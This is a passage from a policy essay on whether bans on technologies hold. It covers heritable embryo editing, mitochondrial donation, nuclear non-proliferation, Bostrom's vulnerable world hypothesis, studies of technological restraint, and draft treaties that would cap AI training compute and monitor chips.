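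In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He of illegal medical practice, fined him three million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Stein (2025) reports that He went "from repentant to defiant" after his release and vowed to resume work on edited babies.

Nobody is known to have followed He Jiankui. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for reproduction, but no pregnancy is known to have resulted. Somebody did break this ban, as the circumvention argument predicts, but so far many fewer people are known to have done so than the argument implies. He Jiankui's punishment may have discouraged others, and so may the evidence that CRISPR can destroy whole chromosomes in embryos, which Egli's group published a year after the sentence.

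The three children could still encourage imitators. He Jiankui told The New York Times in January 2026 that they were healthy, but no independent doctor has confirmed it. Krishanu Saha notes in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that some people take the births as proof that embryo editing is safe. Even if all three children are healthy, that is very weak evidence of safety. A procedure that seriously harmed 63% of children would still have a 5% chance of producing three healthy ones in a row.

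### The start-ups

In August 2025, NPR (2025) reported on the first company to announce that it would try to produce gene-edited babies. Its founders called it the Manhattan Project, and later Manhattan Genomics. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur who had been in a relationship with He Jiankui, ran it with Eriona Hysolli, who had worked at a company that tries to revive extinct species. Tie said they wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". Some observers thought the Trump administration might loosen the rules because it favoured deregulation and fertility treatment.

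Two other companies attracted attention that year. Bootstrap Bio, in California, made intelligence part of its pitch, asking on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes. One of its founders suggested it might run trials on adults in Próspera, the Honduran zone where Minicircle sells its gene therapy. Preventive, in San Francisco, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic disease. According to Sharma's *This startup wants to edit embryos*, its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

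Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio stopped work around the end of 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that the reasons were money and internal conflict. In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which promises to operate only in the United States and to obey federal and state rules. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the company was testing its gene repair technology on cells in New York. None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy.

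Very few couples need editing to avoid a genetic disease. Most carriers of a mutation can have several embryos tested and choose one without the disease. Editing is needed only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Researchers estimated in 2019 that such couples have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. But a report by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society suggested that there might be up to 200 couples in India certain to pass on beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

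Testing also has a long safety record. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told Zimmer that it made no sense to replace a method that people have used safely 15 million times since 1978 (he was counting IVF births) with one "that we can never truly de-risk". He expects the real customers for editing to be people who want improved babies. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, likewise argued that germline modification is only for enhancement, because couples who want to avoid disease can nearly always select an embryo.

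Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, sees a wider medical use. An older woman may produce only one or two embryos per round of treatment, and repairing a faulty one could spare her many more rounds. But editing works best in the first hours after fertilization, before the embryo can be tested, so a clinic would have to inject healthy embryos as well as faulty ones.

A low price could make embryo editing harder to contain. Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024, before he co-founded Preventive, that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapy for a patient often costs millions. Fertility clinics already have most of the equipment. A reliable method is still lacking, but university laboratories are working on one and publishing their progress.

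### Calls for a moratorium and plans to get round the rules

In May 2025, leaders of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. According to Undark, they warned that enhancing a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. The groups' members develop gene therapies for existing patients, so they also have a practical reason to fear a scandal over babies harmed by editing.

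They estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks, so their own moratorium could end before scientists had the answers. Others expected faster progress. Amato thought in June 2025 that the technology might be ready for patients in three to five years, and Berry thought a well-funded group working abroad could produce a pregnancy in one to two years.

After Egli's preprint appeared, the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler also called for a temporary moratorium, in an opinion article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Most countries already prohibit what a moratorium would stop, so it would mainly affect countries without a rule and scientists who might treat a gap in the law as permission. It could also give Congress a reason to keep renewing the rider.

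Tie thinks such efforts are futile, and Kleeman's (2026) profile of her in The Guardian is headlined "There is no way to stop this." The four companies' record so far doesn't support her. Two of them closed before any regulator had to act, and her new company has promised to stay within American law, which it would have little reason to do if the law made no difference.

Tie has proposed using Right to Try laws, which let some seriously ill patients take experimental treatments without the FDA's permission. In an interview with Endpoints News, she pointed to the versions several states have passed as a way to offer heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account of her career.

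Right to Try laws may not cover the plan. They usually apply to a patient with a life-threatening illness, and an embryo in a dish is not clearly a patient. Many also require that the treatment has passed a first safety trial, which the rider prevents. Some newer state laws drop this requirement for treatments designed around one person's genes, so Tie has a better chance under those. But a state cannot repeal federal law, and the FDA could still act against a company that relied on a state's permission. A sympathetic administration might choose not to, and a clinic could then work openly while the rider was still law.

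### Mitochondrial replacement under a ban and under a licence

The same rider blocks mitochondrial replacement, which Britain licenses, so the two countries offer a rough comparison between prohibition and licensing. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Some mutations in it cause severe or fatal disease. To keep a mother from passing these on, a doctor can move her nuclear DNA into a donor's egg whose nuclear DNA has been removed. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

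In 2015 John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico, where no law clearly prohibited it. He chose a male embryo so that the child would not pass the change on. The boy was born in April 2016. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in the United States.

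Britain's Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015 for women at high risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, and decides each patient's case individually. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients, and the Newcastle team had reported eight births. The team measured how much of their mothers' faulty DNA the children had inherited, and it is following their development. Doctors have no comparable record for the three children born from embryos that He Jiankui edited.

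Britain's rules seem to have worked at home. Women with the greatest need could go to a legal clinic, and no British clinic is known to have offered the procedure without permission. But the American ban has mostly worked at home too, and neither country controls what happens elsewhere. According to a summary by the Center for Genetics and Society, the medical news site STAT reported in November 2026 that clinics in countries with weak rules now routinely sell the procedure to foreigners. Many of these clinics promote it as a treatment for infertility, without evidence that it works. Britain's licence doesn't cover infertility, so it doesn't give these patients an alternative to going abroad.

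A licence for embryo editing would probably have the same limitation. It could serve the few couples who cannot have a healthy child any other way, and their children would get proper medical follow-up. But it would do nothing for parents who want a taller or cleverer child, who are the most likely to pay a clinic abroad. It could also make those parents' plans easier, because licensed clinics would perfect a method that other clinics could copy.

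Britain's system also combines licensing with prohibition. It is still a crime there to start a pregnancy with an embryo with edited nuclear DNA, and the rule for mitochondria is a narrow exception to that ban. Penalties deter unlicensed clinics, and the exception removes the strongest medical reason to break the law. Even a narrow exception for embryo editing would be premature while clinics cannot tell which embryos the procedure has damaged.

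## When technologies have been held back: general accounts from 2002 to 2026

People draw opposite lessons from single cases such as cloning and biological weapons, so some writers have looked for general patterns. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which is that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". A capability is something people can do, such as edit a gene, and a technology is one means of doing it. Bostrom reasoned that if nobody takes the direct route to a capability, general progress will either open an indirect route or make the direct one so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

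The conjecture doesn't imply that bans fail. It gives no dates, so a ban could hold for two centuries without contradicting it. People may also get the capability without the forbidden technology, as scientists did when they learned to make stem cells matched to a patient without cloning an embryo. Bostrom also points out that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues. A permanent ban could be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that no ban can be permanent is assuming the conclusion.

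Bostrom's reasoning still counts against permanent bans. If general progress keeps making the forbidden work easier, more people will be able to do it each year, and enforcement will have to keep tightening. The difference between having a capability and using it also matters less when a single breach is enough to defeat a ban, as it might be with superintelligence.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

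In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed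 them. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from household materials |
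| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the enemy could not answer |
| 2b | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith and its hidden risk destroys them | A physics experiment that converts the planet into another form of matter |

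The danger of a hidden risk has some historical basis. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly showed that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

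He also imagines that the atomic scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get one first. Superintelligence could be a similar danger, with a few rivals each accepting a risk to everyone because they expect the others to accept it. A replicator that anyone could build and release would belong to Type 1. Human enhancement, if it did serious harm, would be closest to Type 2b, since each family would gain from its own choice and the harm would come from all those choices combined.

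The claim about surveillance mainly concerns Type 1. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the penalty, and persuading some of them to stop would help surprisingly little. Suppose there are 8,000 such people, and nobody knows how many successful attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If one to ten attackers is as likely an answer as ten to a hundred, or a hundred to a thousand, the chance that *R* attackers are enough is proportional to log *R*. Halving their number then lowers the risk by only

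log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 8%.

Bostrom's own estimate is 5% to 10%. He concludes that if the materials were available everywhere, states might need to watch everybody closely enough to stop each attempt. Domestic surveillance would not restrain the states themselves, so Type 2a dangers call for effective global governance, meaning an authority able to inspect states and compel them to obey. Some dangers might require both surveillance and global governance.

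Critics object that such powers could themselves cause a catastrophe, and Bostrom acknowledges much of this. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and let an intolerant majority punish unpopular beliefs, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government would have no rivals to show that another system worked better, so if a harmful ideology took hold, political progress might end permanently. Surveillance might also provoke some people into the attacks it was meant to prevent.

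How far this counts against surveillance depends on the size of the two risks. Suppose surveillance cut the yearly risk of devastation from 0.1% to 0.01% but added a 0.1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject surveillance. Bostrom doesn't attempt this comparison, and says his paper offers no overall judgment. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rightly complains that critics often miss how conditional Bostrom's claim is. But Bostrom also suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. A future government could switch such a system on for its own purposes, so people would face much of the risk of tyranny even if no black ball ever appeared.

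### How often people hold back

Bostrom doubts that relinquishment can do much, though he supports slowing particularly dangerous lines of research. Grace (2022), who founded the research group AI Impacts, is more hopeful. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argues that people often slow valuable technologies out of caution, without a world government or extraordinary self-denial. One of her examples is the American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her other examples include fracking, genetically modified food and nuclear energy.

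Grace also thinks people overestimate economic pressure. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. If people can neglect penicillin for a decade without any ban, the economic pressure a ban has to overcome isn't irresistible. Grace lists these technologies from her own knowledge and calls some of the entries guesses, so the list shows that restraint happens but not how often.

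AI Impacts then looked for cases more deliberately. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which somebody might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing. By 2023 they had studied three cases closely, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

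| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, national bans and costly safety rules |
| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Medical ethics and the boards that enforce it |

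AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa, draws lessons from the three cases. Social norms were powerful, especially when regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. Regulators tend to refuse approval because they get the blame for approving something harmful and little credit for approving something useful.

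A few scientists can also set or lift a taboo while a field is young. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

Holding a technology back can also create reasons to keep holding it back. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest slowed construction from about 1970. With fewer plants, engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and the high cost then discouraged further construction. Geoengineering has a similar problem, since opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe and also oppose the experiments that could show that it is.

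Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether the people who could have developed these technologies were really tempted to. Most of the benefit of a nuclear plant or a faster vaccine goes to the public, and no company could have collected trillions of dollars by cooling the planet. So these cases are weaker evidence about AI, whose developers can charge for what they build.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more cases in a working list of about 160, many of which still need investigation. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) presents some of the cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. Nobody built the bomb Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A treaty ended the kind of weather modification that the United States had tried in Vietnam. English investors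 avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

It is often hard to establish why a technology was held back. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the view that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring, but weak batteries may explain more of it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were both risky and very expensive, and may have been abandoned for either reason or both.

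Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that states built better than the ones states abandoned, and many decisions left no public record. Later readers may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. If governments had considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40, historians who knew about all 60 but only 10 of the 40 would count restraint in 10 of 70 cases, or 14%, when the true share was 40%.

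It is just as easy to overstate how often governments show restraint. If half of the 40 cases of apparent restraint involved technologies that would never have worked, governments showed restraint in only 20 of the remaining 80 cases, or 25%. Grace, AI Impacts and Maas all searched specifically for examples of restraint, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their lists.

### Nuclear weapons

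The count is better for nuclear weapons, because researchers have tried to list every country that considered building them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) reports that about 31 countries at least explored the idea, 16 or 17 started a weapons programme (summaries of the paper differ) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later dismantled its bombs. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states, which held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. By a common estimate, more than forty countries could build a bomb within a few years if they chose to, though some scholars think this underrates the difficulty.

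The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. The treaty had no effective verification and an initial term of only 25 years. Its early members did not include France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan or South Africa. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995. North Korea is the only country to have joined and then built a bomb, but this is weaker evidence that the treaty works than it seems, because countries that wanted a bomb could stay out.

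Other pressures probably explain much of the restraint. American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own bombs, and the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan into ending secret weapons programmes. Nuclear energy also helped, even though it gives a country skills and equipment useful for making bombs. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that a civil programme makes a parallel weapons effort more likely to attract attention and makes sanctions more costly for the country. These effects exist largely because governments feared that reactors would lead to bombs and made policies to prevent it.

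Levite (2019) argues that alarmist intelligence estimates credited countries with an intention to build nuclear weapons when they had little or no desire for them. This may be true of many of the 31 countries, which would make it less impressive that most of them stopped.

The treaty also came under strain in 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran. Iranian hardliners wanted to leave after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections, referred the country to the UN Security Council. They argued that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear facilities from attack (Sinaiee, 2026, *Calls to quit NPT grow in Iran as critics warn of strategic trap*). Lawmakers pressed for a bill to withdraw, while the president repeated that Iran did not want nuclear weapons (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). By mid-October, Iran had not decided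 whether to leave (Inkstick, 2026, *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?*). Using force to uphold a ban may destroy a programme, but a government that expects an attack whether or not it stays in the treaty has less reason to stay.

A ban that freezes the advantage of a few countries can evidently still attract the rest if most of them have little wish for the weapon or get something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty froze the advantage of five countries, and nearly every other country eventually joined. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers draw a different lesson from the failed American plan of 1946, which rivals could not be expected to see as fair. They take it to show that such a ban is unlikely to attract other countries.

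Each additional nuclear-armed state adds to the danger, so holding the number to nine is a considerable success. But Korzekwa notes that if a single powerful AI system could endanger the world, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still not be good enough.

### Conditions that favour a lasting ban

The cases these writers describe suggest four conditions in which a ban lasts, though none of the writers gives a full list. Each condition reduces either the number of actors who could break the ban or the chance that any one actor will, which are the two quantities in the survival model described earlier.

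A ban is easier to sustain when it has to restrain only a few capable actors. Maas notes that countries found it easier to give up a technology when a single institution controlled it, since one decision could end the work. Nuclear weapons came close to this because only governments could afford them.

A technology is also easier to hold back when the work needs something scarce that inspectors can see. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and a reactor is hard to hide. AI development is harder to monitor. Korzekwa observes that a data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one updating a search engine. For now, chips are a better target for monitoring than buildings. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, governments could monitor chips largely because making advanced ones is so complex and centralised.

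A ban is easier to keep if few people want the forbidden thing or if they can get most of its benefit another way. Stem cells made without embryos gave researchers most of the benefit of research cloning, and American protection gave West Germany most of the benefit of having its own nuclear weapons. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each improved model.

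Finally, anyone tempted to break a ban should expect to suffer for doing so. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because almost everyone knows it would do them no good. If every developer believed that superintelligence would kill its makers, hardly anyone would try to build it. But developers disagree about the danger, and whoever thinks it is smallest is most likely to go ahead. Someone who edits an embryo has even less to fear, because the child bears most of the risk.

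A ban can work without all four conditions. Nuclear material is scarce, which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons even though many governments have badly wanted them. Cloning needs no rare material, but it has few customers. The conditions can also disappear. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if somebody had already trained a catastrophically dangerous AI system, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips able to run it, which might be prohibitively difficult. Preventing the training would take far fewer resources.

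### Slowing the dangerous technology and speeding the protective one

Even if a ban can't last, it may change which technology comes first. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. This strategy, which he calls differential technological development, is compatible with the completion conjecture because it concerns only the order in which inventions arrive. It requires some warning of what an invention will do, so Bostrom revises his urn metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour and tying some together with strings, so that pulling out one brings others with it.

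The risk depends on how long a dangerous technology exists before there is a defence against it. If the technology arrives in 20 years and the defence in 40, and each unprotected year carries a 3% chance of disaster, the chance of disaster before the defence arrives is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Delaying the dangerous technology by ten years lowers this to about 26%, but if the ban also delays the defence by ten years, the chance is 46% again. A ban broad enough to stop research on defences can therefore cancel the whole benefit of the delay, as Drexler and Kurzweil had warned. Bostrom accepts that the approach offers no solution where protection remains much harder than destruction.

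The best order for developing human enhancement, nanotechnology and AI is harder to determine. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom preferred to have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would mostly supply faster computers and make AI harder to contain. This argument assumes that the superintelligence is safe. If nobody yet knows how to control one, building it first replaces the danger from nanotechnology with a larger danger from AI.

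### Enhancement as an alternative to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI worldwide and would use the time to make people more intelligent. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue human goals.
2. The first serious failure could kill everyone, so researchers could not learn from it and try again.
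3. Today's researchers are unlikely to solve the problem before somebody builds such a system.
4. Much more intelligent people might solve it, or might at least recognise when a proposed solution would fail.
5. Governments should therefore stop the AI work first and allow human enhancement to continue.

The plan needs a very long halt. A child born from an embryo edited in 2035 would not be a trained researcher until about 2060. Present methods of embryo editing could change only a few of the many genes that influence intelligence. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but no known method makes a healthy adult much more intelligent. Enhanced people might also build AI faster, and some might do it in secret.

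Like the Extropy Institute in 2000, others think people must join with machines to keep up. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding Neuralink, a company that implants electrodes in the brain. On this view, AI will advance whatever governments do, and people who can't think as fast as it does will lose all influence over it. The best protection is therefore a direct connection between brain and computer. So far, surgeons have implanted these devices mainly in people with paralysis or other serious conditions, to restore lost abilities.

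A faster connection between brain and machine would not make the brain think faster. If the machine did most of the thinking, the person might have no more control than someone typing at a keyboard, and somebody would still have to make the machine safe. Trials of brain implants take years, while AI companies release better models every few months. Joining with machines therefore looks like a poor way to win a race against AI, though it might be useful if a halt gave people decades to develop it.

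A ban on enhancement would defeat both plans, and it would also make a moratorium on AI harder to end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes lifting such a moratorium once people are justifiably confident that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. If researchers with enhanced intelligence could reach that point in 25 years and ordinary ones would need 50, banning enhancement would double how long the moratorium had to last. If the chance of a breach were 2% each year, the chance of the moratorium lasting long enough would fall from about 60% to 36%.

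A ban on AI could weaken a ban on enhancement. Parents would gain little in the job market by paying for a cleverer child if machines could do nearly all mental work better than people. A ban that kept such machines from being built would keep human intelligence scarce and valuable, giving more parents a reason to visit a clinic abroad. Governments that had stopped AI might also want more capable scientists and soldiers, and so be slow to enforce the ban on enhancement.

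Bans on AI and on human enhancement would help each other in some ways. Halting AI would remove the main reason to merge with machines, and forbidding enhancement would prevent people from becoming better at evading the halt. The moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would leave room for narrow AI in biology and medicine, so it need not stop research on disease. Someone who fears both the transhumanist and the machine outcome can consistently support both bans. But they would have to either keep superintelligence forbidden indefinitely or rely on unenhanced people, with only limited AI to help them, to make it safe.

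## How a ban on advanced AI would be defined and checked, 2023 to 2026

A government banning superintelligence must write a rule against something nobody has built. The rule must also stop developers well short of superintelligence, because nobody knows how capable a system must become before people lose control. Campaigners first proposed setting the limit by comparison with an existing system, and then by the amount of computation used. In late 2026 OpenAI suggested a limit based on a measured ability.

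### The pause letter and the first draft treaty

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky declined because he thought the letter asked for too little.

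No leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk, who signed the letter, founded an AI company the same year. Even if companies had agreed to pause, nobody could have checked compliance, because the letter did not define "more powerful". A company could have kept training and argued that its new model was less powerful than GPT-4.

Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Miotti (2023) and Akash Wasil, proposed a limit on AI training that outsiders could in principle check. Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, and the size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, this takes. The treaty would ban systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. It would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it took. Members would review the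 limits every year, because better methods would let developers achieve the same results with less computation.

The treaty set a strict cap of 10^24 FLOP, which covered possession and use as well as training. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so members would have had to switch off a product that millions of people were using. The checks were much weaker. Members would report their own large stocks of hardware and would promise only to negotiate over outside investigators and an enforcement agency. No government adopted the treaty, but a more detailed draft two years later used the same cap.

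### What the 2025 draft would forbid

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a halt is the only acceptable response to the danger and might have to last for decades. They call the numbers in the draft best guesses.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Unlike the prohibitions in the Biological Weapons Convention, these limits apply whatever the developer's purpose, so inspectors would need to establish only the size of a training run and the methods it used.

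| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The last rule would stop developers from continuing to improve powerful models that predated the agreement. People could keep using existing models, whereas Miotti's treaty would have outlawed any above its cap.

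Scher and colleagues set the main limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Several models from 2025 already slightly exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

A fixed limit allows more capable models every year. The draft uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve about as much as one of 2.7 × 10^25 in late 2023, roughly the size of the run that produced GPT-4. The later draft is therefore considerably looser than the earlier one, although both set the same limit.

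### Finding and watching the chips

The draft relies mainly on controlling AI chips to enforce its limits on training, because chips are easier to control than training methods. They are expensive and specialised, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. A training method can fit into a short paper and be copied for free.

The proposal measures computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Chips would count as one cluster if they shared a site or a fast connection, or worked together on the same task.

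Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. The draft suggests combining compulsory declarations with sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence reports and tips from whistleblowers. It rejects voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Newly made chips would be easier to track from the factory.

Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips were doing. Running an existing model would usually be legal, while training a new one might not be. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually tell the two apart, but at first inspectors would need continuous physical access. That access would expose commercial and military secrets, a drawback Scher and colleagues accept.

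The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement, because they lead the field and no agreement could work without them. The council would approve challenge inspections, which one country demands of another, but it could take new decisions only if both members agreed. As written, this rule seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could veto action by the UN Security Council over biological weapons. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's own intelligence gathering, such as satellite surveillance.

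### Countries that stay out

According to the paper, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members would therefore deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. They could then use diplomatic pressure and sanctions and, if those failed, "other means at their disposal", which could include sabotage or military force.

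The Non-Proliferation Treaty operates with a few nuclear-armed states outside it. Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement could not work if even one outsider had a superintelligence, which they consider as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The threats they propose might persuade a small country but would be much less credible against a nuclear-armed one, as the Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban showed.

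Members might also leave. The draft lets monitored data centres keep operating, so a country that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips. With 100,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would extend the time needed to perhaps a decade or more, according to the paper, but everyone would lose the benefits of the AI they already had. Scher and colleagues chose to let the data centres keep operating partly because they thought governments were more likely to accept it.

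They also acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers. They answer that a private company with an obedient superintelligence would have far more power, with only a handful of people in charge. That is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but anyone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

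### Why 16 chips would be slow

A training run of F operations on C chips, each doing r useful operations a second, takes

F / (C × r) seconds.

An H100 rarely runs at full speed during training, because it sometimes sits idle until data arrives. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a run at the draft's main limit of 10^24 operations (F) on 16 chips (C) would take about 156 million seconds, or five years.

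That is a strong deterrent to a small group with one unmonitored cluster, but the same cluster could reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model, in about six months. It could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, in 18 days.

Better methods would steadily weaken the deterrent. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, the same 16 chips could match today's run of 10^24 FLOP much sooner:

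| Years of progress | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 200 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1 week |

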